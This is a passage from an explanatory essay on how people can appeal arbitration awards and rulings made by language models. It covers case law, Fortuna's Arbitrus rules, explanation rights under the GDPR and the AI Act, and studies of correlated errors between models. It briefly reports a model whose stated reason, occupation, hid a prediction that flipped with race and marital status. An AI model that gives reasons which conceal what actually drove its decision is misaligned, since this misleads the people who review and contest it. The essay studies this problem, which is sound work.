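- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

None of these covers an honest mistake about an email. The roofer could say that an arbitrator who never opened exhibit 14 refused to hear it, but he would have to prove that it went unopened. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an award stands as long as the arbitrator was at least arguably interpreting the contract, even if he got it badly wrong. Nor can the parties write a broader right of appeal to the courts into their contract. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the statutory grounds are exclusive. (Some American courts also cancel awards for "manifest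 disregard of the law", but they disagree about whether that survived *Hall Street*, and it rarely succeeds.)

International awards are in much the same position. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards. A court may refuse if the arbitration agreement was invalid, if the loser had no proper chance to present a case, or if the award went beyond what the parties had submitted. It may also refuse if the procedure differed from the one the parties had agreed, if a court in the country where the award was made has cancelled it, or if enforcement would violate public policy. The Convention does not let a court refuse an award simply because it is wrong. The rule about agreed procedure could still help a loser who agreed to a human arbitrator and can prove that software made the decision.

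English law gives slightly more scope for appeal. A party can appeal on a point of law with the court's permission, but the parties can agree to exclude that right, and many standard arbitration rules exclude it.

The parties can also appeal privately, but only if both agree to it. The AAA has had optional appellate rules for this since 2013. A panel of new arbitrators, normally three, can correct a material and prejudicial error of law or a clearly wrong finding of fact, and can replace the award with its own. This would suit the roofer's complaint, but three arbitrators would probably cost more than his claim is worth. He would also have needed the contractor's agreement, which is easier to get before the award is issued.

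*LaPaglia v. Valve* tests whether section 10 covers an arbitrator who relies on AI. In April 2025 a customer of Valve, the video game company, asked a federal court in California to cancel an award against him. He alleged that the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT to write an article, had issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, and had relied on facts that were not in evidence. He argued that an arbitrator who hands the decision to AI exceeds his powers.

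The legal argument is reasonable, because agreeing to let a particular person decide hardly means agreeing to let that person delegate the decision. The evidence is weaker, because a quick award and an anecdote are also consistent with an arbitrator who works fast and likes new software but still decided the case personally. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether an award made with AI can be enforced, according to the National Law Review.

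### Awards that no human makes

Some companies offer arbitration in which software makes the decision. Evans (2026), a Boston lawyer, argues in *The Silicon Arbiter* that US courts cannot enforce such an award under the Federal Arbitration Act, even if both parties knowingly agreed to it. He assumes that the agreement is valid and asks only whether the winner can have a court confirm the award, which turns it into an enforceable judgment.

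Evans starts from the Supreme Court's rule that the words of a statute keep the ordinary meaning they had when Congress enacted them, which for the Federal Arbitration Act was 1925. Dictionaries of the period defined an arbitrator as a person, and the Act lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them". Section 10 lets courts cancel awards for corruption, partiality or misconduct, which Evans treats as failings of someone who could have behaved better. On his reading, software can produce a biased or invented result without being guilty of any of these, so a court would have no ground for cancelling the award. Evans calls this the "vacatur gap" and takes it as evidence that Congress had only human arbitrators in mind.

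The dictionaries are weaker evidence than they seem, because every arbitrator in 1925 was human and editors had no reason to consider an alternative. Evans also says section 9 requires arbitrators to sign the award, but its text contains no such requirement. His argument from section 10 is better, but it proves less than he claims, because courts also can't overturn an award when a human arbitrator honestly misreads a contract. Much of the gap therefore already exists. The new danger is that a model could slightly disfavor a group such as subcontractors across thousands of awards, and no court could call that partiality.

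Imre Szalai, a law professor, thinks the Act is flexible enough to let parties choose a machine as arbitrator. In the second part of *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026), Evans replies that two people can also agree by contract to be bound by a coin toss, but that does not make the coin an arbitrator. If parties cannot add to the grounds in section 10, he says, they cannot redefine "arbitrator" either. David Horton, another professor, agrees with Evans that the Act covers only human arbitrators, but believes each state could then decide whether to allow robot arbitration.

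If Evans is right, a loser who owes money has a defence when the winner asks a court to confirm the award. This defence has some value, but it is not an appeal, and the winner could still sue for breach of the agreement to accept the result. A claimant whose case the AI rejected gains even less, because they still have no decision in their favour.

Evans's test for an award that AI drafts and a person issues is whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. The arbitrator needs the evidence and expertise to assess the draft, must be free to reject it, and must take personal responsibility for the result. Checking for obvious errors is not enough. He thinks the AAA's system probably passes. To show that it failed in a particular case, the losing party would want to compare the draft with the final award, but the AAA does not let the parties see the draft.

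### Who hears an appeal from Arbitrus

Arbitrus, a system built by the start-up Fortuna Arbitration, does much more of the arbitrator's job. Under version 1.1 of Fortuna Arbitration's rules, Arbitrus manages the exchange of documents, conducts a hearing in writing and issues the ruling. A human agent of the company signs the award "on behalf of Arbitrus.ai". This arrangement would probably fail Evans's test, because a person who signs on behalf of a machine is hardly taking personal responsibility.

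People hear the appeals. The company's Administrative Committee decides whether to accept an appeal, then either hears it or appoints a human arbitrator. The rules define an arbitrator as an employee or agent of Fortuna, so the reviewer works for the company whose product is under review. This is similar to the reconsideration Mrs Hale gets from a second official in the same department. The loser can appeal on four grounds.

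| Ground | What the loser must show | How much weight the reviewer gives to Arbitrus's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | Arbitrus did not follow Fortuna's rules | Not specified |
| Hallucination | Arbitrus invented a case or fact, and this was serious enough to change the outcome or do considerable harm to public policy | None: the reviewer decides the point afresh (de novo review) |
| Completeness | The ruling relies on a rule that is irrelevant to the dispute | A lot: the reviewer intervenes only for an abuse of discretion |
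| Groundedness | The source that Arbitrus cites has nothing to do with the rule it is meant to support | A lot: the reviewer intervenes only for an abuse of discretion |

These grounds cover errors that people associate with chatbots but exclude most of those they associate with judges. In an example from the rules, Arbitrus accepts a video of someone breaking a vase as sufficient proof although the person's face is hidden, and the loser cannot appeal on that point. An appeal over the roofer's overlooked email would probably fail too, because the rules exclude complaints that Arbitrus considered a fact inadequately.

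A successful appellant may get a corrected award or a new trial without administrative fees, but the reviewer cannot reverse Arbitrus on the merits. The rules do not specify whether a person or Arbitrus conducts the new trial. If Arbitrus does, and nobody has changed the system since the first trial, the appellant could well get the same result.

Anyone who has agreed to these rules should request written reasons before the arbitrator is appointed. Otherwise, Arbitrus has to give reasons only if the arbitrator thinks them appropriate, and without them it is hard to tell whether the award relied on an invented case. One rule gives the loser 30 business days to appeal and another gives 90 days, so it is safer to assume the shorter period. The loser must also finish this internal appeal before going to court.

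Fortuna may publish its appeal rulings in anonymous form, and published rulings bind future cases. In this respect the rules are better than many public systems. The Australian tribunal members who rejected the use of averaged income to calculate Robodebt debts could not bind decisions about later debts.

### The founders' test of 100 cases

Fortuna's founders have tested Arbitrus themselves and describe how it works in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025). According to the paper, Arbitrus reaches a result by combining predictions rather than by reasoning. Several statistical models each predict who should win, and the system combines their votes, giving more weight to the more accurate models. Language models then search for relevant cases and write an explanation of the result.

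This makes the appeal rules look odd, because three of the four grounds mainly let the loser attack the explanation, which the system writes after it has picked the winner. If Arbitrus invents a precedent while explaining why the roofer lost, the invention cannot have caused the result, which came first. Fortuna's rules do allow an appeal when an invented case leads to a dismissal, even if the claim would have failed anyway. But if the new trial uses the same statistical models, the roofer could lose again, even if the new explanation cites only real cases.

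For the test, the founders used a language model to write opposing briefs in 100 hypothetical disputes, most of them about contracts, and gave each pair of briefs to Arbitrus. Human researchers graded the rulings and found no invented facts or cases, no ruling that failed to answer the question in dispute, and two rulings that relied on irrelevant law.

Even if all 100 rulings were as clean as reported, the system could still make a fair number of errors in other cases. A system that invented something in 3% of its rulings would get through 100 cases without an invention about one time in 20. The briefs were also short, and the founders say that real disputes, with parties who hide facts or change their arguments, need separate tests.

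More seriously, the test did not measure whether the right side won. A ruling counted as complete if it resolved the dispute, whichever way it went. Nobody had established the correct outcomes beforehand, so the results cannot show how many losing parties would have deserved to win an appeal.

The grading also looks generous. In one case an insurer refused to pay for a factory fire, blaming poor maintenance. Arbitrus ruled for the insurer and relied on *Palmrose*, an Oregon decision about whether a state guarantee scheme covered the policy of an insolvent insurer. The decision has very little to do with maintenance, yet the researchers recorded no irrelevant law in any of the insurance cases. In a dispute over mining rights, the award declared that the landowner had won, then concluded that the landowner should win if the mining company could not show that it had followed the rules, which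 was the main question in the case.

The respondent, the party defending the claim, won 66 of the 100 cases, and the insurers won 10 of the 12 insurance disputes. Gandall and colleagues accept that this could indicate a structural bias, but think the respondents more likely had better legal arguments. Either is possible. A language model wrote both sides' briefs, so it may have written stronger ones for respondents.

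They also argue that a machine cannot be partial as a human arbitrator can, and that its code would reveal any cheating. The code would reveal an instruction to favour a named company. But a model that has learned from past awards to favour insurers in general has no such instruction in its code, and the bias would show up only in a comparison of many results. A single losing party who appeals under Fortuna's rules cannot make that comparison.

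The founders describe human review of each ruling as a check for new clients that Fortuna can phase out once it has confirmed that the system works, and they expect to phase out appeals gradually as well. They think parties who dislike a ruling should amend the machine for the future. Two large companies that trade with each other every week might accept that, but the roofer, with one claim and one contractor, would have lost his $20,000 before the amendment could help him.

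## Getting the reasons and the record, and deciding how closely to review

In an invented case, a bakery orders an oven for delivery by 1 March, under a contract that entitles it to £200 for each day of delay. The oven arrives on 11 March and the bakery claims £2,000. The supplier's sales representative says the bakery's manager waived the payment in a phone call. The manager denies it, though she did email afterwards: "The 11th will have to do." A language model reads the file and rules for the supplier.

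To appeal, the bakery needs the ruling, the reasons and its own copy of the evidence. These are enough to show that the model cited a nonexistent case or got a date wrong, but not that something went wrong before the model started writing. Suppose clause 14, on the last page of the contract, allows only a signed document to change the terms, and the ruling never mentions that clause. The bakery can't tell from its documents whether the model overlooked the clause or the software cut off the last page. The remedy depends on which happened, because the same model might get the case right once it has a missing page, but could easily miss the clause again if it had the page all along.

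### What the record should contain

A judge's file holds what the parties submitted and what happened in court. When a language model makes the ruling, the record also has to show what the software did with that material.

| Item | What a reviewer can check with it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions as the system received them | Whether every page reached the model in readable form | Nobody can tell a missing document from an overlooked one |
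| Instructions | Whether the model had the right legal test, in neutral wording | A wrong rule that affects every case looks like a one-off mistake |
| Model version and settings | Whether the same system gives the same result again | A rerun tests a different system |
| Retrieved sources | Whether the cases are real, current and relevant | A failed search looks the same as a misreading |
| Output, including any working | What the system wrote before anyone changed it | Only the polished version survives |
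| Human edits, with times | Which findings a person made or changed | The person's role rests on their own account |

Software can shorten documents for ordinary reasons, such as limiting computation. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave their models only the first 6,000 characters of each US Supreme Court opinion for this reason. That is sensible in an experiment on classifying cases by subject, but it would be a serious fault in a ruling.

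Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked language models to explain why a set of rules had refused a request. With extended reasoning off, four of the models cited facts whose correction could reverse the refusal in 40% to 77% of cases, compared with 89% to 99% with it on. A reviewer who knows only the model's name could easily rerun the oven case with the wrong setting.

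If the model version and settings are available, the reviewer can run the case 100 times. The result was stable if the supplier wins 97 of those runs, but close if it wins only 55. AI companies retire old models, so the bakery should ask for the record, and ask that it be preserved, as soon as it decides to appeal.

### The right to an explanation

An individual can use data protection law to get part of this record. (The bakery cannot use the GDPR if it is a company, because the GDPR protects only people.) The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her uncreditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her, including a score, showed very good credit.

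An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency had not sufficiently explained the woman's score to her. The agency supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When she challenged that refusal, the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert thought the woman needed the data used, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

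The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms she could understand. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a bare formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not. The agency also had to explain why the real result differed from the one it had reported. The judges linked this to the right to contest an automated decision, which is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for the decision. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

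The "actually applied" standard is hard to meet with a language model. A lender can disclose its instructions and the applicant's data, but it cannot extract the principles the model used to weigh them. It can still change the income figure, run the model again and report the result. The judgment does not mention version numbers or instructions to a language model, so an applicant would have to argue that these are part of the procedure. British courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

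Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in one way, because it also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to systems the Act treats as high-risk. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system, not its developer, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed most of the high-risk rules. For systems used in fields such as essential services and the administration of justice, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The amending text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter and the provision on dates does not name it, so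 as written, the right has applied since August 2026.

One of the postponed sections contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, so an organisation can argue that no system is high-risk before December 2027 and that nobody owes an explanation under Article 86 until then. A claimant can answer that the legislators chose what to postpone and did not postpone this right. Both readings are arguable, so in late 2026 it is safer to rely on the GDPR and cite Article 86 as a second ground.

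The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if the system's design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The duty to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months has also been postponed, so an appellant cannot yet count on the logs existing.

### Why the stated reasons may not explain the result

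Even a complete record includes only the reasons the model wrote, which may not be what produced its answer. Researchers test this by changing something in the case and checking whether the answer changes.

Sadhu and colleagues told seven models to name the legal authority they relied on and then decide. The researchers then substituted an unrelated authority and kept the facts the same. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. This clearly concerns the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but hardly the ban on torture in Article 3, so replacing Article 8 with Article 3 should usually change the verdict of a model that relies on the article. Across all the tasks, the models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. But on human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the substitution changed only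 30% to 77% of verdicts, depending on the model and the task.

These figures should be interpreted with some care because two different articles can properly lead to the same verdict, as Sadhu and colleagues accept. In another test, they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and at most 22% of answers changed, but they left the surrounding text in place, and a good lawyer could often have answered from that alone. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026.

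A control test in the same study may matter more to an appellant. The researchers reworded the question in 30 human rights cases without changing its meaning, and 14% to 23% of verdicts changed, depending on the model.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports tests of 16 leading models on maths problems and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In general-purpose models, deleting one sentence of the reasoning changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Some models trained specifically to reason did better. The test probably overstates how little the answers depend on the reasoning, since a sound argument with two independent grounds still supports its conclusion when one is removed.

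*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people predict what the models will do, but it includes an exception. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned over $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, without mentioning race or marital status. When the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the model predicted the opposite. One example doesn't show how common this is, but a loan refusal with reasons like these would look neutral to an appeal court.

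An omission from a model's stated reasons does not always mean they are flawed, and judges also leave things out of their rulings. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the answer.

Reasons can also be true and still mislead the person who relies on them. In one of Arunkumar's cases, a family was ineligible for public housing for two reasons: its assets exceeded $100,000, and it owned a suitable home. The model mentioned only the assets. A family that spent the money down and reapplied would be refused again. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason had this defect. The strongest models, however, gave adequate explanations for 92% to 99% of such refusals. All the models were explaining decisions made by fixed rules,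 which is presumably easier than explaining their own.

An appellant should therefore ask for every ground that would have been enough on its own to decide the case. If the bakery also lost because it gave notice of its claim too late, it gains nothing by winning the argument about the phone call.

### What a reviewer can still test

A reviewer can check much of a ruling without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning. The reviewer can look up each case to confirm that it supports the point, and compare the stated facts with the file. For example, the model may have written that the manager "accepted the new terms" when her email shows that she accepted a new date. Checking the logic takes only careful reading, which would show, for instance, that a customer can put up with a late oven and still want the £200 a day.

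The reviewer can also change one fact and run the model again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that the rerun needs a fresh session, because a model that can see its first answer may be biased towards it. One rerun proves little when rewording alone can change a verdict, so the reviewer should repeat the test and include reworded versions for comparison.

Suppose the supplier wins 80 out of 100 runs on the original file, 78 when the reviewer removes the email, and 76 when the reviewer only rewords the question. The model called the email decisive, yet removing it changed the results no more than rewording the question did. The supplier may still deserve to win, but the reviewer has good reason to doubt that the ruling explains why it won. Errors of citation, fact and logic fit the existing grounds of appeal, but reruns are a new kind of evidence, and a court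 might refuse to consider them.

### Whether a model has earned deference

An appeal court that defers to the first judge asks whether that judge could reasonably have made the finding on the evidence. Under de novo review, the court decides for itself what the right finding is. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court gave three reasons for deferring to trial judges on the facts. The trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. Trial judges also gain expertise, because finding facts is their main job and they do it regularly. Repeating their work on appeal would use a great deal of the courts' resources and probably add little accuracy.

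The first ground for deference fails for a model that read a file, because it never saw the manager or the sales representative, and the reviewer has the same two written statements it had. This may not settle the matter in the United States, though, because under *Anderson* deference extends to findings that a judge makes from documents alone. The case for deferring to a model then depends on its expertise and on the resources needed to do the work again.

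Being trained on more law than any judge has read does not show that a language model decides cases well. A trial judge has a public record of decisions, including those that higher courts overturned. In *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Daniel Ho says that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform and what mistakes they make. He also cites more than 1,700 legal cases involving invented facts, cases or laws. This alarming total is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many cases involved AI without such trouble.

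This ground could justify some deference to a model. If independent tests showed that a particular version rarely made mistakes in late-delivery disputes, a reviewer would have a reason to hesitate before overturning its ruling in such a dispute. That reason would not apply to custody disputes or to the next version.

### Schlegel's case for a fresh decision

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Judge Scott Schlegel, who sits on a Louisiana appeal court, argues for reviewing everything in an AI-assisted decision de novo, without deference to the original ruling. He would consider extending this standard from points of law to findings of fact, rulings on evidence and awards of damages. His main argument is that a judge can explain how she weighed the evidence, while nobody can see how a model weighed it. The model may also have learned biases from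 training data that the appeal court can't examine.

The experiments on stated reasons support him. If the reasons may not have produced the result, a reviewer who checks only whether they are coherent could approve a decision that depended on something else. De novo review avoids this problem because the reviewer does not need to know how the model reached its answer.

His proposal is too broad, however, if it covers every decision in which a judge used AI. A judge who hears both witnesses, believes the manager and then uses a chatbot to tidy the prose has still weighed the testimony in person, which is what justifies deference. If any use of AI meant losing that deference, judges would also have a reason not to disclose it. It would be better to set the standard of review separately for each finding, with deference for what a person found after hearing the evidence and none for what a model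 found from the papers. That is possible only if the record shows who did what, which is why the history of human edits matters.

Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, compares an AI draft to a law clerk's. Appeal courts treat an opinion that a clerk drafted as the judge's own. The comparison works as long as the judge checks the draft, but Ehrlich points out that the overload that makes AI attractive to courts also leaves less time for checking. He prefers to catch mistakes earlier. One California appeal court, in Riverside, sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal and lets them argue against it. A court could openly do the same with an AI draft and ask the lawyers what the analysis got wrong.

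Schlegel accepts that de novo review would add to appeal courts' work and could slow cases down. He also thinks the standard should be able to change if AI systems become easier to explain.

### The late oven under both standards

If the contract contains clause 14, the standard of review hardly matters. The reviewer would decide afresh under either standard whether the clause defeats a waiver made by phone, because that is a point of law, and the bakery would probably win. Without clause 14, the outcome depends on what the manager said in the call.

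A reviewer who defers asks whether a reasonable decision-maker could have believed the sales representative. The email is consistent with his story, so the answer is yes, and the bakery loses even if the reviewer would have believed the manager. Under de novo review, the reviewer weighs the statements independently. The email accepts a date without mentioning money, and the representative may have written his statement months after the call, so the bakery could well get its £2,000.

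The bakery would have little ground to complain about the first result if a judge had watched both people give evidence. Its complaint is much stronger when the first decision-maker only read their statements. But a reviewer who reads the same statements is also poorly placed to find out who is telling the truth. In this dispute, being able to question both witnesses for 20 minutes would help the reviewer more than any change in the formal standard of review.

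De novo review can be expensive. Suppose a human reviewer needs two hours to check whether the finding was open on the evidence and six to decide the claim afresh. At £100 an hour, de novo review costs £600 in a dispute over £2,000, and a thousand such appeals take 6,000 hours instead of 2,000. It can also make outcomes worse, because the reviewer's answer replaces the first one. This would happen if the model were right in 85% of the disputes that reach appeal and the reviewer in 80%. Deciding afresh only the finding that the bakery challenges would save much of the time, because nobody disputes the delivery date or the arithmetic.

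A second language model could read the whole file in minutes, which removes most of the objection about time. It should reach its own view before it sees the first ruling, because that ruling might sway it. Even then, a fresh reading helps the bakery little if the second model misreads the email in the same way.

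## Whether a second model makes the same mistakes as the first

Nobody can predict whether a second model would misread the email in the bakery's case as the first one did. But researchers can count how often two models both get a case wrong over many cases, and use that count to estimate how useful an appeal from one model to another is.

### Two models and 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical example, two language models decide the same 1,000 cases and each gets 100 wrong. Each case can only go for or against the claimant, so when both models are wrong, they have given the same ruling. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model that hears the appeal errs in 10% of the cases the first model got wrong, the same rate as in the other cases, so both models are wrong in 10 cases.

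Mistakes are related if the same things mislead both models, such as an ambiguous email. The error correlation, *r*, measures this. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the models err in exactly the same cases. When each model has an error rate of *p*, chance alone makes both err in a share *p*² of cases, and the share cannot be higher than *p*. The correlation is how far the models have moved from *p*² towards *p*, which gives:

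chance that both err = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If each model is wrong in 10% of cases (*p* = 0.1), then out of 1,000 cases both are wrong in 10 when the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0, in 29 when it is 0.21 and in 55 when it is 0.5. When *r* is 0.5, the reviewing model is still right in 90% of all cases, but it repeats more than half of the first model's mistakes.

If a court sent every case to the second model and let its ruling prevail, the error rate would stay at 10% on average, whatever the correlation between the two models' errors. At a correlation of 0.21, the second model corrects 71 of the first model's 100 errors, but it also makes 100 errors of its own, 71 of them in cases the first model got right. Review lowers the error rate only if wronged parties appeal more often than others, or if the reviewer has new information or is more accurate than the first model.

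### Who appeals

People who lose a case often know something about whether the ruling is wrong. The bakery's manager, for instance, remembers the phone call. Suppose that losers appeal 60% of wrong rulings and 10% of right ones. Then 60 of the 100 wrong rulings and 90 of the 900 right ones reach the reviewing model.

| Error correlation | Wrong rulings corrected, of 60 | Right rulings overturned, of 90 | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
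|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 9 | 55 |
| 0.21 | 43 | 7 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 5 | 78 |

Without appeals there would be 100 errors. In every row, 40 of them remain because the wronged party never appealed. As the correlation rises, the correction rate (the share of wrong rulings under appeal that the reviewer puts right) falls from 90% to 71% and then 45%. The false reversal rate (the share of right rulings under appeal that the reviewer overturns) also falls, from 10% to 5%. A reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the first model overturns fewer right rulings, but this prevents far fewer errors than the missed corrections add.

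If a share *a* of wronged parties and a share *b* of the others appeal, appeals lower the error rate by (*a* − *b*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*). With the appeal rates above and a correlation of 0.21, the reduction is 3.6 percentage points. If 20% of wronged parties appealed instead of 60%, it would be 0.7 points. It could be smaller still if many wronged parties never saw the decision, as happened in Michigan.

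The calculation assumes that wronged parties are equally likely to appeal whether or not the reviewing model would agree with them. In practice, they may appeal glaring mistakes more often, and any reviewer is more likely to catch those.

### What a panel of models adds

A court could also ask several models and follow the majority. If their errors were independent, the average of *n* votes would have one *n*th of the variance of a single vote. Correlation raises that variance by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the panel carries as much information as a smaller number of independent votes:

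effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of 0.21, five models count as 2.7 independent votes and eleven as 3.5. The total can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or 4.8, however many models the court adds. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two. A system that adds more models at each appeal would gain little after the first few.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use this formula but warn that it does not predict the majority's accuracy, which also depends on the pattern of shared errors. In their simulation, some of the judges shared a bias and went wrong together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even as its majority decisions got worse.

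### How often models err together outside law

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, two different sets of instructions. The judges picked the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs for which the researchers already had a trusted label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

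Stronger models shared more of their errors. On 400 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. At that correlation, the two models in the invented example would share 60 errors, and 80 would remain after the appeals. The estimate is uncertain because each model made only about 30 errors. The researchers give a range of 0.42 to 0.68, and even the lower end is double the figure for the small models.

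Better models may still leave fewer people with a wrong ruling. Two models with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors would both be wrong in 29 of 1,000 cases, and so would two models with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.21. At the same appeal rates, about 40 errors would remain with the better pair and 64 with the worse pair. But appeals would remove only 10 errors with the better pair, compared with 36 with the worse pair. As models improve, an appeal to another model could become less useful to the people who still lose wrongly.

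*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same link between accuracy and shared mistakes in much larger groups of models. It used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. After allowing for both factors, more accurate models still agreed more often on wrong answers.

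The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of *r*. In a case with two possible outcomes, two wrong rulings always agree. The figure is more relevant where a ruling can be wrong in several ways, such as an award of damages. If two models independently reach the same wrong sum, their agreement looks like confirmation.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models agree than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The questions were difficult general-knowledge and reasoning problems. The models are old by late-2026 standards, but Hossain and colleagues found high correlations in much newer ones.

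*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The majority was wrong on 37% of the questions where the models disagreed and 9.1% of those where all nine agreed. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to send a case to a person, but unanimous agreement does not show that the ruling is right.

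Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. This is awkward for appeals because an appeal court would normally want reasons, but one experiment with short sentences is weak evidence about long rulings.

### Errors that models make with confidence

A court might let the first model's confident rulings stand and send only the doubtful ones to a second model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement on material such as student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The first judge was Jev, a system that picks from a fixed set of answers and gives a confidence score but no reasons. The second was one of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

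Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 mistakes that Jev had made with high confidence and looked at how the three language models had judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. More expensive models from the same companies repeated almost as many. Passing the doubtful items to a second judge saved money, but it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off.

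Some of these answers may have been wrongly counted as mistakes. Of the 72 items that Jev got confidently wrong and several people had marked, the markers disagreed with one another on 62. They may also have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the models. The same problem could arise in law, where a tribunal may apply a settled practice that does not appear in the file. Two models without that information would agree on the wrong result.

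### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Part of any correlation comes from some cases being harder than others. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cases are easy, with a 5% error rate, and 200 are hard, with a 30% error rate. Each model still makes 100 errors. Even if the models have nothing else in common, both will be wrong in about 20 cases instead of 10, and the correlation will be 0.11.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, uses such examples to argue that whether models agree "too much" depends on what a researcher counts as independent, and on which models and questions the study includes. The figures of 0.21 and 0.56 may therefore not hold in other studies. However, question difficulty does not seem to explain most of the correlation between models' errors. Kohli compared the panel with simulated models that found the same questions hard but otherwise erred independently. The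 simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between strong models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

If both models misread the email, the bakery loses its appeal whatever the cause, but a court that wants to fix the problem needs to know why they made the same mistake. The court needs more evidence if the case is hard because the file contains too little, and a different reviewer if the models share a blind spot.

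Nobody has established why models share blind spots. Possible causes are that they learn from overlapping collections of web text, go through similar training, and learn from one another's outputs. For example, Perplexity's Decider, which Rao and Callison-Burch tested alongside Jev, was trained partly on examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled. A court could therefore pick a reviewer from another company and still get one trained on the first model's answers.

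### Evidence from legal questions

None of the experiments described so far used legal cases. The legal evidence is thinner, but it points the same way.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a court that does not already know the answer cannot tell which model to believe. Like Kim and colleagues' figures, the 87% describes which wrong answer the models chose, so it is not a value of *r*. Researchers have also compared two models on disputes from Kleros, an online arbitration service, which are closer to appeals than exam questions are.

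Many legal questions have no agreed correct answer. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 language models from six companies to name a reasonable quantity in 25 situations, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They put the same situations to 500 people, about half of whom gave a reasonable quantity and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers, but on most questions they varied much less. For example, nearly every model said the landlord should give 24 hours' notice.

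The models' answers also tended to be more favorable to the government and to companies. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions where this happened.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
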